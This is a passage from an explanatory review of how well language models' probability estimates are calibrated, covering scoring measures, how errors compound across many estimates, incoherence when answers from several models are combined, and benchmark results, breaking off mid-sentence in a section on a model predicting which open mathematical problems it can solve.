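# Calibration of language models' probability estimates, and what happens as they state more of them

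## What a calibrated probability is and how a language model gives one

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. People sometimes ask them for probabilities. A doctor may want the chance that a patient has a certain disease, and a programmer may want the chance that the model's answer is right. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the claims are true, so that about 80% of the claims given an 80% probability turn out true. Researchers study how well calibrated models are, what shifts their probabilities, and how much it helps to correct the probabilities afterward or train the models further.

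Many tasks call for more than one number. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer about a model named Jev, describes a customer who complains that a third payout in one week has bounced and that two contractors need their money by Friday. The company's software has to decide which team should take the message, whether the customer needs a reply today, how frustrated the customer is, and whether the message asks for a refund. Jev returned 0.97 for the billing team, 0.89 for a reply today, 0.66 for "frustrated" on a four-step scale and 0.07 for a refund request. Software can act on these numbers before anyone reads the message. Suppose calling in an employee costs the company 1 unit and missing an urgent message costs 10. Calling someone in then lowers the expected cost whenever the chance of urgency is above one in ten, but the software can rely on that threshold only if one in ten messages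 given a 0.10 chance of urgency are in fact urgent.

A model may need to state dozens of probabilities about a long contract or a patient's record. The evidence is divided on whether these estimates get worse as the model states more of them, partly because studies use the same terms for different measures.

### Calibration, discrimination and coherence

A model is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p for every value of p, where p̂ is the probability the model gives a claim and Y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. This condition applies to groups of claims. A single false claim that the model gave 90% is almost no evidence about its calibration, because one in ten such claims should be false.

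Calibration also depends on which claims the model is asked to judge. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) illustrates this with spam filters. Suppose an email's wording is ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Such an email is spam 91% of the time at a company where half of all mail is spam, but only 53% of the time where a tenth is. A model that is given only the email produces the same probability for both companies, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. Molas advises users to recalibrate by adjusting the probabilities with a rule fitted on their own past cases. By this argument, a model can't be calibrated for every user at once, but it can still be calibrated on one defined set of questions, which is what studies test.

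A forecaster in a city with rain on 30% of days can announce 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated. But this forecast lacks discrimination, meaning that its numbers do not separate rainy days from dry ones, so nobody can use it to choose a dry day. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a language model can likewise reach a calibration error of zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher probability attached than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as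 a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that inflates all its probabilities by the same amount keeps its AUROC, because only the ranking counts.

Probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another, which anyone can check before the outcomes are known. If exactly one of four teams must handle a message, the four probabilities must sum to 1. "A and B" can never be more likely than A alone. When probabilities break rules like these, at least one of them must be wrong. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev 30 tasks that tested the second rule, and it broke the rule in 54% of 15,000 responses. Coherent probabilities can still be badly calibrated. For example, giving each of the four teams 25% on every message is coherent whatever share of the messages each team actually handles.

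### Scoring a set of probabilities

Suppose that a model gives ten answers, attaches 90% to each and gets seven right. The gap between stated and observed is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to a mixture of probabilities. The researcher sorts the claims into groups with similar probabilities, takes the gap within each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

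ECE = Σ (claims in group / all claims) × |share true in group − mean probability in group|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, so it doesn't require grouping the answers. Lower is better. For ten answers given at 90%, seven of them correct, the score is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25. If the model had stated 70% for every answer, it would have scored 0.21. Other ways of assigning probabilities to the same ten answers show how much the measures can differ.

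| Probabilities for ten answers, seven of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 100% for five answers, all right; 40% for five, two right | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 90% for the seven right answers; 80% for the three wrong ones | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

A model that assigned a probability of 90% to each of its right answers and 80% to each of its wrong ones would have the worst calibration in the table, but a user could still separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly with a cutoff of 85%.

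A model gets its best expected Brier score by stating the true chance that a claim is true. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. If the chance is q and the model states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q. The 0.25 in the example splits the same way, into 0.04 for stating the wrong level and 0.21 that would remain whatever single probability the model stated for all ten answers. ECE is not proper, because a model can bring it to zero by giving every claim the same probability, equal to the fraction of claims that are true.

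The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, and it penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a model gives a false claim a probability of 99% instead of 90%, the logarithmic penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, while the Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. Many later corrections use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale that similarly stretches differences between probabilities near 0% and 100%. On this scale, 50% is 0, 90% is 2.2 and 99% is 4.6.

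Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose a model gives a probability of 62% to five answers, four of which are right, and 78% to five more, three of which are right. If groups are ten percentage points wide, the two sets fall into separate groups, each with a gap of 0.18, so the ECE is 0.18. If a single group covers 60% to 80%, the mean probability is 70% and seven of the ten answers are right, so the errors cancel and the ECE is zero. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, use 15 groups of equal width, whereas Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, use groups with equal numbers of answers. Calibration errors from studies that group answers differently are not directly comparable.

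Chance also creates gaps between stated probabilities and results. If a model's 70% claims come true 70% of the time in the long run, the share that come true will still differ from 70% by an average of about 11 percentage points in batches of ten, and about 1 point in batches of a thousand. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of Jev's kind, allows for this by comparing each model's calibration error with the error that a perfectly calibrated predictor would show in a sample of the same size. Few studies do this. Seven right out of ten at 90%, the example above, is weak evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated model would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

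### Four sources of a probability

**Token probability.** A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers with access to these probabilities can read them directly. Deußer and colleagues did this with two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. They gave each permitted answer a one-token code such as A or B, ran the model once without letting it write anything, and rescaled the probabilities of the codes to sum to 1. The rescaling changed little, because the codes already held a median of 0.997 of the probability for Qwen and 1.000 for Gemma. For free-form answers, Lin and colleagues describe a variant that appends a true/false question to the model's own answer and reads the probability of "True". Researchers can instead multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in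 the answer, but this penalises long answers, since twenty tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.12. They often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities to correct for this.

A **stated probability** is a number, such as "80%", that the model writes when the user asks for one. This works with any model that writes text, including commercial models whose makers don't release token probabilities, and it is the only one of these numbers that ordinary chatbot users see. The model generates the number the same way it generates any other text. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to state its confidence, and their results suggest that it would write a figure such as 96% only if that exact figure appeared in its training examples.

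**Agreement between samples.** A user can ask a model the same question twenty times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If fourteen runs end in the same answer, that answer gets a probability of 14/20 = 0.70. This doesn't require access to the model's internals or asking it for a number, but it takes twenty times as much computation, and with free text someone has to decide which differently worded answers count as the same. The method also measures consistency rather than truth, so a wrong answer that the model gives in every run still gets 1.00.

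**Decision models.** TypeSafe AI released Jev on 15 September 2026 as a model that returns probabilities and writes no text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines a decision model by its interface. The caller sends a text or data record with one or more questions, each with its own list of permitted answers, and the model returns a probability for every answer. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it accepts new lists with each request. Jev handles choices among up to 255 options, ratings on a scale of 2 to 10 described levels, and yes/no questions. TypeSafe calls the yes/no type "Noul", which is short for Bernoulli according to *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026). Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI soon released their own products, which are listed in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026).

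In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), attributes calibrated probabilities to a training method named reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. The company has not published the reward, the training data or the architecture. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers from the first nine days after the release and found no accuracy advantage for this kind of readout over comparable token probabilities. Several of the open imitations in their survey just read the token probabilities of the permitted answers. So a decision model is a new product for the user, but its output is not always a new kind of quantity. Jev also returns a field named "confidence", which is easy to mistake for a probability. For a choice among n options it equals (n × highest probability − 1)/(n − 1), so if the most probable of three options has a probability of 0.60, the confidence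 is 0.40.

### Why the sources disagree within one model

Lin and colleagues give the main reason, which is that a token probability applies to one way of expressing a claim, and the same claim may be expressed in many ways. One of their test questions asks for any prime number below 208, and 46 answers are correct. A model that always answered correctly could still spread its probability evenly, putting about 2% on each prime. Its samples would agree just as rarely, but it should state a probability close to 100% that its answer is correct.

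To measure the effect, they held GPT-3's answers fixed and trained it on addition and subtraction problems, once to state a confidence and separately to give a probability of "True". They compared both with the untrained model's token probability for the answer. On new questions with several correct answers, the Brier scores were 0.22 for stated probabilities, 0.34 for "True" and 0.37 for the answer's tokens. On multiplication and division problems, each with a single correct answer, the order reversed, with scores of 0.16 for stated probabilities, 0.12 for "True" and 0.10 for the answer's tokens. The stated probabilities did no better there than giving the same probability for every question. These results cover only one old model on arithmetic, but they show that "the model's calibration" is meaningful only if one specifies which probability is being measured.

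Training also makes a model's token probabilities and stated probabilities differ. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that tuning a text predictor into an assistant tends to make its token probabilities less calibrated, and that either kind of probability can be well calibrated when the other is not. Tang and Zheng cite earlier work in which the option with the highest first-token probability was not the one the model chose when it wrote out its answer.

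### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

If a weak model and a strong model each compute 952 − 55 and then state the probability that their answer is right, the weak one may properly report 40% and the strong one 99%, because each is judging a different claim, that its own answer is correct. A forecast of rain in Geneva tomorrow is about the same event whoever makes it, so if two good forecasters give different probabilities, they have different information. The kind of uncertainty also differs. With enough knowledge, a model could in principle assign 0% or 100% to every arithmetic answer, but even the best-informed forecaster would remain uncertain about some events.

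Confidence and the probability of an event also run on different scales. A model normally reports confidence in the answer it gives, so on a yes/no question sensible values lie between 50% and 100%, and "no, 90% sure" means a 10% probability of the event. Pooling these confidence values can hide a bias. A model that leans towards "yes" will be overconfident when it answers yes and underconfident when it answers no, and the errors may cancel when averaged. Deußer and colleagues score Jev's yes/no questions on the probability of "yes", so that this bias stays visible. They score its multiple-choice questions on the probability of the top option.

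### Three meanings of "more numbers"

A model may have to give several probabilities for one question, such as one for each of four teams, each possible diagnosis, or each range of next year's inflation. If the options are mutually exclusive and cover every case, the probabilities must sum to 1, so overestimating one option means underestimating at least one other.

A model can also be asked many separate questions at once. Deußer and colleagues asked Jev 28 yes/no questions about each of several thousand online comments, one per emotion, with all 28 in a single request. OpenAI's product takes up to 400 questions in a request, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The probabilities don't have to sum to 1, but it matters whether the answers can influence each other. Jev evaluates each question independently of its answers to the others, whereas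 a chatbot writes its numbers one after another and predicts each one from text that includes the earlier ones.

Linked probabilities that are later combined raise a further difficulty. In *Jev-IDS* (2026), a study of network security, Jev judges whether traffic is malicious and which category it belongs to, and ordinary program code decides what becomes an alert. The probabilities of two events may not determine the probability that both are true. In the case of the bounced payouts, the customer needs a reply today with probability 0.89 and is frustrated with probability 0.66. The probability of both could be anything from 0.55 to 0.66, and the product, 0.59, is correct only if the two are independent. Errors can also grow along a chain. A plan with five steps, each with a 90% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones do, has a 59% chance of working. If the true figure for each step is 80%,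 the plan's chance is 33%, so an error of 0.10 in each step's probability becomes an error of 0.26 in the plan's probability, which the user acts on.

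## What theory predicts when an answer needs many probabilities

The claim that a model's probabilities get worse as it states more of them can mean three things. Suppose a company asks a model for the chance that each of five stages of a building project will finish on time. Each number might be less accurate than if the company had asked about that stage alone. Or each might be just as accurate, but small errors might compound when the company multiplies the numbers to get the chance for the whole project. Or the numbers might contradict each other, for instance if the model gives the whole project a higher chance of finishing on time than the stage least likely to do so.

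Each possibility needs a different kind of evidence. Only an experiment can show whether individual numbers become less accurate. Researchers would have to ask a model the same questions separately and together, then compare both sets of answers with the outcomes. They can calculate how errors combine once they know the size and direction of each error. They can find contradictions by checking the numbers against each other, even before any stage has finished.

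### How errors combine

Suppose a model gives a 90% interval, meaning a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value, for next year's sales in each of ten unrelated markets. If the intervals are calibrated and independent, all ten will contain their true values only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A user would be wrong to treat all ten together as 90% reliable, even though each interval is sound. For a 90% chance that all ten hold, each would have to be about a 99% interval.

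The 35% figure assumes that the intervals hold or miss independently. If the markets rise and fall together, so that the intervals all hold or all miss, all ten hold 90% of the time. If exactly one interval misses each year, and they all miss equally often, the ten never all hold in the same year, although each still holds in nine years out of ten. So even when every interval is calibrated, the chance that all ten hold can be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

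Errors in the probabilities themselves can also grow along a chain, as in the earlier five-step plan. The table extends that example to projects of other lengths. Each stage has a 0.9 chance of finishing on time if the earlier ones do, but the model states 0.8.

| Stages | Correct chance | Chance from the model's numbers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
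| 5 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 10.5 |

Each stage multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.8. The difference peaks at about 0.27 with six or seven stages and then shrinks, because both chances approach zero.

Errors in opposite directions largely cancel. If the model states 0.85 for two of the five stages, 0.95 for two more and 0.90 for the last, the product is 0.587, close to the correct 0.590. If it instead states 0.85 for all four of the stages it gets wrong, and still 0.90 for the last, the errors compound and the product is 0.47.

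The same holds for sums, which people use to estimate totals, such as how many of 100 invoices are fraudulent. Suppose the errors in the 100 probabilities average zero and have a standard deviation σ of 0.10. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the error in the total is

σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

If the errors are independent, this comes to 1 invoice. A correlation of only 0.2 between the errors raises it to 4.6 invoices. If every probability is 0.10 too high, the total is 10 too high. Correlated errors are likely when all the numbers come from one model, since a model that overestimates fraud on one invoice will probably do so on the next. Asking about more invoices does not make such errors cancel out.

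The highest of many estimates tends to be too high, even if the errors are independent and average zero. Suppose ten job candidates each have a 50% chance of doing well, and the model's estimates follow a bell curve centered on 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 65% on average, and the highest of a hundred would be about 75%. A user who looks only at the top candidate will therefore find the model overconfident, and longer lists will make the overconfidence worse.

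### Numbers written one after another

A chatbot that writes a list of probabilities might also make new errors, because each number it generates can depend on the earlier ones. The chance that it writes the list a, b, c is P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b), so a different first number can change every number after it.

Such influence could help a model that has already written 50%, 30% and 15% for three of four exclusive options, because it can use those numbers to work out that 5% is left. The influence could also do harm if one inaccurate estimate shifts the later ones towards it.

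*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) found that question order clearly affected the answers of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers described a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and said that one of them had recently performed surgery. The models estimated how likely that person was to be the doctor. They also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, either at the start of the conversation or at the end. When the question about shares came first, Claude gave 100% in all 210 sessions. When it came last, the median was 95%. On a scale from 0 (order made no difference) to 1 (the two sets of answers did not overlap), the effect was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people in an earlier study.

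This is probably because both models almost always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. By Bayes' rule, anyone who has performed surgery must then be the doctor. So the earlier number seems to have made the later one more consistent with it, but also more extreme. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the question, since asking about nurses' duties might shift the estimate even if the model hadn't yet written a number.

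Other studies disagree on the direction of the influence. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that a number in the prompt pulled seven models' estimates towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An instruction to restate every number before answering weakened the pull slightly on all five test items, but with so few items this may be chance. By contrast, *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that when a model drew random numbers and could see its earlier draws, each new number tended to move away from the last. Neither experiment asked for a list of probabilities, so neither shows which way such a list would drift. In either case, several estimates in one reply are not independent. Jhang (2026) makes this point about five estimates of the same quantity in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. By the formula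 above, averaging those estimates removes less error if their errors are positively correlated.

### Error build-up in long text

Theory is more developed on how errors build up in generated text of any kind. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compare how uncertain a model is about its own text with how well it predicts human text. Both measures average −log p̂, where p̂ is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. This average is the model's entropy when taken over its own text and its log loss when taken over human text. A model has calibrated entropy if the two are equal. Its text tends to become incoherent if entropy is higher than log loss, and repetitive if entropy is lower.

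The two can diverge because a model learns to predict the next token of human text but, in use, continues from its own output, including its mistakes. Cao and colleagues cite a result that the gap at the t-th token is at most ε + √(εt), where ε measures how far the model's distribution is from that of human text. Ignoring the small first term, this limit doubles when the text becomes four times as long. The actual gap may be much smaller.

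They measured the gap in four families of models, with up to 72 billion parameters, as the models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly over a passage, while the entropy of the models' own text rose. On articles and stories, the gap shrank roughly in proportion to model size to the power −0.05, so a model a thousand times larger would still have about 70% of it. On code the power was about −0.3, which would leave about 13%.

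One explanation is that a model makes errors when it writes something that appeared only once in its training text. In a simplified version of the problem, the chance of this is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training text and α describes how quickly word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. For ordinary prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more training text barely reduces the chance. For code, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −1/3.

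These results bear on stated probabilities only indirectly, because entropy describes how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A model can assign nearly all of that probability to the token "80" even if 80% is a poor estimate of how often such claims come true. The mechanism could apply to a list of numbers as well as to a story, so it is plausible that the fortieth probability in a list is less reliable than the first. But the entropy results don't establish the size or direction of any such effect. Most of the models tested were plain text predictors. Tuning them into assistants lowered their entropy, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little.

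### When coherent answers do not fit together

Asking for each probability separately prevents the estimates from influencing one another, but nothing then makes them consistent. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) studies systems that divide a problem among several models. In one example, four models each estimated the chance that a particular sector would produce the largest stock market launch of an American AI startup in 2026. The sectors were infrastructure, model labs, applications and everything else, and each model saw only its own. The estimates were 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71. Exactly one sector must come first, so they should sum to 1, but they sum to 2.50. If a program treated them as fair prices and bought four bets, each paying 1 if its sector came first, it would pay 2.50, get back 1 and lose 1.50 whatever happened.

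Kotawala measures incoherence as the distance from the stated probabilities p to the nearest coherent set r:

ε* = √(Σ (pᵢ − rᵢ)²).

When exactly one of the options must happen, the nearest set of probabilities that sums to 1 usually comes from subtracting the same amount from every number. Here the four numbers sum to 2.50, which is 1.50 too high, so subtracting 0.375 from each gives 0.015, 0.355, 0.295 and 0.335. The distance between the two sets is √(4 × 0.375²) = 0.75, or more simply (2.50 − 1)/√4.

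Kotawala describes each of the four answers as well calibrated for the question its model received, but this could not be true across many such groups. Exactly one of the four options comes true each time, so calibrated probabilities must average 25%. Probabilities that regularly sum to 2.50 average 62.5%, so their ECE is at least 0.375. Sums that are consistently above 1, or consistently below it, are therefore evidence of miscalibration even before the outcomes are known.

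Suppose each model's own answers are coherent, and a program combines them by copying each number from the model responsible for it. Kotawala proves that the combined set is certain to be coherent if and only if no rule links questions that belong to different models. In geometric terms, the set of coherent combined answers must be the Cartesian product of the models' own sets of coherent answers, which means that any coherent answer from one model can go with any coherent answer from another.

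Without a linking rule, the squared distance of the combined set is the sum of the models' own squared distances, which are all zero. With a linking rule, some combination of numbers satisfies every model's own rules but violates that rule, and the models could return that combination. In the example, each model answered one yes/no question, for which any number between 0 and 1 is coherent, so requiring each model to be coherent ruled out no answers. The theorem shows that contradictions are possible, but not how often they occur.

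Kotawala measured how often combining answers from different models makes them incoherent. The test used 402 groups of questions linked by "not", "and" or "or", and 67 groups of mutually exclusive options from the prediction market Polymarket. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B) stated each probability eight times. Kotawala averaged the eight, adjusted each model's answers to be coherent within each group, and then took each question's answer from a randomly chosen model. Repeating this random selection four times per group produced 1,876 combined sets. Because each model's answers were coherent before they were combined, any incoherence in these sets came from mixing the models.

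| Questions in the group | Rule for a coherent set | Incoherent sets |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive options that cover every case | The probabilities sum to 1 | 94% |
| A; not A | The probabilities sum to 1 | 66% |
| A; B; A or B | "A or B" is at least as likely as either, and at most their sum | 43% |
| A; B; A and B | "A and B" is at most as likely as either, and at least their sum minus 1 | 33% |

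Any disagreement, however small, breaks a rule that fixes a sum, whereas the rules for "and" and "or" allow a range of values. The 66% failure rate is also close to the design's maximum of 75%. In a quarter of the draws, both questions go to the same model, whose answers already sum to 1, so those sets cannot fail.

These percentages include even tiny departures from coherence, and about half of the sets were within 0.004 of a coherent one. In a repeat with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 97.8% of the sets of exclusive options were incoherent, but the average distance from coherence fell from 0.118 to 0.072. When four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the four models, 22% to 60% of the distance remained, depending on the relation, so differences between models are not the only cause.

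A program can repair incoherent probabilities by projection, which means replacing them with the nearest coherent set. As long as the outcomes obey the assumed rule, projection lowers the group's total squared error by at least ε*². In the sector example, the total falls by 0.56, so the Brier score improves by 0.14 per question whichever sector comes first.

This guarantee does not hold for the logarithmic score. The repair cuts one sector's probability from 0.39 to 0.015, so if that sector comes first, the penalty rises from 0.9 to 4.2. Dividing every number by 2.50 would also make them sum to 1, but would leave that sector at 0.16. The laws of probability do not determine which correction is better.

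In the test, the repair lowered the Brier score by 0.014 for "not", 0.008 for "and" and 0.005 for exclusive options. For "or", the score rose by 0.003, which may be chance. Kotawala attributes the rise to a few groups whose recorded outcomes broke the rule.

Kotawala also tried three ways to make the models' answers consistent with one another without this calculation, but all three fell short. These attempts used groups like the four sectors, in which each model had seen only its own option.

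- **Web search.** Each model received five search results about its option. Over 30 groups, the average distance rose from 0.260 to 0.283. The worst case was a question about the world's population in 2027. Every model found much the same United Nations estimates and gave its own range a chance of around 70%, so the total reached 2.22.
- **A prompt describing the full set of options.** The average distance on the same 30 groups fell to 0.066, but 53% of the groups were still more than 0.05 from coherence, and five became worse. In a related test on 100 groups, a list of the alternatives cut the distance from 0.235 to 0.090. An added instruction that the probabilities must sum to 1 made no clear difference.
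- **Another model to reconcile the numbers.** Over 100 groups, the average distance fell from 0.214 to 0.028. It stayed above 0.05 in 15% of them, and seven groups became worse.

Only web search failed outright; the other two removed most of the incoherence. Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison also favours projection, because the program received the rule as an input while the models had to infer it from text. The program cannot calculate a projection unless someone has written down how the questions are related.

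A planning model that could query the others repeatedly and submit all the final numbers itself did better than any of the three. With GPT-5.5 in that role, all 200 sets were coherent, but this took nearly seven calls per option instead of one. Kotawala also reports that, for groups linked by logical relations, asking for a group's probabilities together gave more accurate answers than asking for them separately, with Brier scores of 0.153 and 0.220 respectively.

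## Tests of one probability at a time

Tests of one probability at a time provide a baseline for judging whether a model's fortieth probability is worse than its first. In these tests, researchers have found expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.01 to above 0.5, depending on the model and the questions.

### The first studies

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models trained only to predict text, with up to 52 billion parameters. They labelled the possible answers with letters and read the token probabilities of the letters. The larger models were well calibrated on a wide range of tasks, and a few solved examples in the prompt improved calibration further. Calibration got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the models chose too rarely.

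The models' probabilities were less reliable for answers they had written themselves. Without examples, the models gave most of these answers, right or wrong, a probability of about 50% of being true. With twenty examples, the probabilities were reasonably calibrated.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained the largest model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. After training on trivia alone, it had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. On a story-completion task, its AUROC was only 0.61 and its Brier score was 0.43, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always giving 50%. Its probabilities on that task were nearly all too low. When they added this task and two others to the training, its Brier score on story completion fell to 0.11.

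Lin and colleagues ran into a similar problem with stated probabilities. They trained GPT-3 to state, for each arithmetic question, the share of questions of that type it got right. The median share was 21% in training but 65% on the test questions with several correct answers. GPT-3 stated higher probabilities on the test questions, but not high enough, and its ECE was 0.16. Always stating the single probability that worked best in training would have given an ECE of 0.31.

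Both studies showed that a model can have usable information about its own accuracy, but neither showed what an ordinary user gets by asking a chatbot how sure it is. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked five models with no special training to answer questions from eight sets and state their confidence. The models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. GPT-3 had an average ECE of 0.52, and GPT-4 had the best of the five, at 0.18. GPT-4 also had the highest average AUROC, but at 0.63 it was not far above chance.

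When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, it got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was fairly low, at 0.064, but the identical confidence scores could not be used to identify the wrong answers.

The agreement among a model's repeated answers provided at least some of the information missing from its stated confidence. On the same kind of problem, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. When Xiong and colleagues instead sampled five answers to each question and measured how often they agreed, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The improvement was smaller on other subjects, and the average AUROC over five question sets rose from 0.56 to 0.73.

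### Easy and hard questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets, following a preregistered plan. On most sets, the models reasoned briefly, answered and stated how likely the answer was to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, they gave every option a probability, and the researchers scored the probability of the chosen answer. The table averages the eleven models' results.

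| Question set | Correct | Mean confidence | ECE, best to worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ: science questions | 96% | 91% | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| SAT-EN: reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| BoolQ: true/false trivia | 82% | 92% | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| LSAT-AR: logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | 0.01 to 0.57 |
| LifeEval: a person's age at death | 53% | 61% | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| HaluEval: judging an answer supplied by the researchers | 52% | 69% | 0.02 to 0.45 |

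Michael and colleagues report 88% confidence and 79% accuracy overall. Weighting the six sets equally gives 80% and 73%, a similar gap. But the models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four.

Psychologists call overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence varies less than accuracy does. A model that always said 85% would be 25 points overconfident on questions it got right 60% of the time and 10 points underconfident on questions it got right 95% of the time. How overconfident a model appears therefore depends partly on how hard the questions were.

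Difficulty depends on the model. Four of the eleven, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, solved at least 95% of the logic puzzles, and their ECEs were between 0.01 and 0.15. The other seven solved 29% to 45%, but their mean confidence was between 64% and 90%, so their ECEs were between 0.32 and 0.57. These figures cover only 86 of the 230 puzzles, because the researchers excluded any puzzle for which at least one model didn't return a usable reply.

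Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. A typical question is how old an American man will be when he dies, given that he has lived to at least 25. The model gives an age and the probability that this age is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the correct probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' mean confidence was 34%, but the correct probability was 10%. For 20 years, the corresponding figures were 81% and 92%.

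The models differed greatly in how much they adjusted to the margin. Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, barely adjusted, so its overconfidence rose almost point for point with difficulty. The five models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.04 against 0.15 for the other six. They also rounded less, giving multiples of five about 61% of the time, compared with 91% for the others.

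Some of this advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public and probably in the models' training text. Michael and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning for signs of recall. It found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in almost none from the two Claude reasoning models. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only responses with no such evidence, but that left 45 responses from DeepSeek-R1 and 35 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, too few to say much about either model.

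Memorization could distort results on the other sets too, since the answers to published trivia questions are even more likely to be in training text. It would raise accuracy, and if confidence rose less, the model would look underconfident.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, avoided the problem by writing 200 new multiple-choice questions and keeping them private. Fifty of them are meant to be unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered each question three times. The best Brier score was 0.103, shared by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

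Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score from guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time. A perfectly calibrated model can also score worse than that, though the researchers count it as poor calibration. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% scores 0.24. A safer threshold is 0.25, because a perfectly calibrated model's expected score can't be higher than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, so it was clearly miscalibrated.

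Overconfidence is no longer universal on questions of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four of ConfidenceBench's categories. In the study by Michael and colleagues, o3 answered 98% of both the science and the reading questions correctly, but its mean confidence was 83% on science and 76% on reading.

### A model's chances of solving open problems

Exam questions have known answers, and strong models get most of them right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) set a much harder test in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. It gave each a probability of success. Copies of the model then worked on the problems for about three weeks, with web search and computing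 tools.

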